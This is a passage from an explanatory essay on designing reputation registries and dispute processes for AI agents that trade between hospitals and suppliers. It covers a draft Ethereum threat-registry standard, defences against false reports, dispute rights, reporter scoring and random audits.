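*ERC-8259*, a draft standard posted on a forum for Ethereum developers, shows why this delay is needed. It proposes a shared registry of threats posed by AI agents, and programs that consult the registry would reject any agent reported for an attempted exploit. The draft lists false reports as a risk, but the possible defences are still under discussion. They include requiring several people to sign important updates, confiscating a deposit from reporters who lie, and limiting how fast a score can change.

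Each defence would also hold back some true reports. If three hospitals have to sign a report, the first victim can't warn anyone until two others have suffered the same loss. A deposit discourages liars, but also hospitals that are right and can't prove it, and those hospitals already have reasons to keep quiet.

In a reply on the forum, the operator of a service that scores agents' accounts adds that having too little evidence about an agent isn't the same as having evidence against it. His service gives a separate confidence level with each score. A hospital that receives reports in this form can review an unknown agent more closely and refuse a proven offender, instead of treating both as untrustworthy.

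### Disputes and checks on reporters

The FTC's results are the best support for a right to dispute. Roughly four out of five people who disputed an error got at least one change, which suggests that the people described in a record can find mistakes that its keepers have missed. To get a mistake corrected in the same way, the supplier has to see the report, know which order it concerns and have someone other than the accuser review its objection.

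This conflicts with protecting hospitals from retaliation, because an order number reveals who complained. A trusted intermediary could reduce the conflict by sending other hospitals only the finding, without the reporter's name. The supplier would still usually learn which hospital had complained, so the supply contract would also need to forbid retaliation. ERC-8004 already lets anyone reply to a rating and lets reviewers withdraw their own ratings, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no withdrawals. A right to correct a report may achieve little if nobody has to consider the correction.

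Hospitals can use the results of disputes and audits to score one another as reporters. If a review confirms 18 of hospital B's 20 disputed or audited reports, B gets a beta score of 19/22, or 0.86. The score should also account for the reporter's interests. Clinic C could earn an excellent score by reporting truthfully about every other supplier, then lie about the one whose parent company partly owns the clinic. Members should therefore declare such ties, and the hospital should give C's reports on that supplier little weight, however accurate its other reports are.

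Disputes also don't catch false praise, because no supplier will complain that a report is too favorable, so someone has to look for it. If clinic C reports 200 good orders and invented 40 of them, a reviewer who asks for the delivery and inspection records of ten orders chosen at random has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one invented order.
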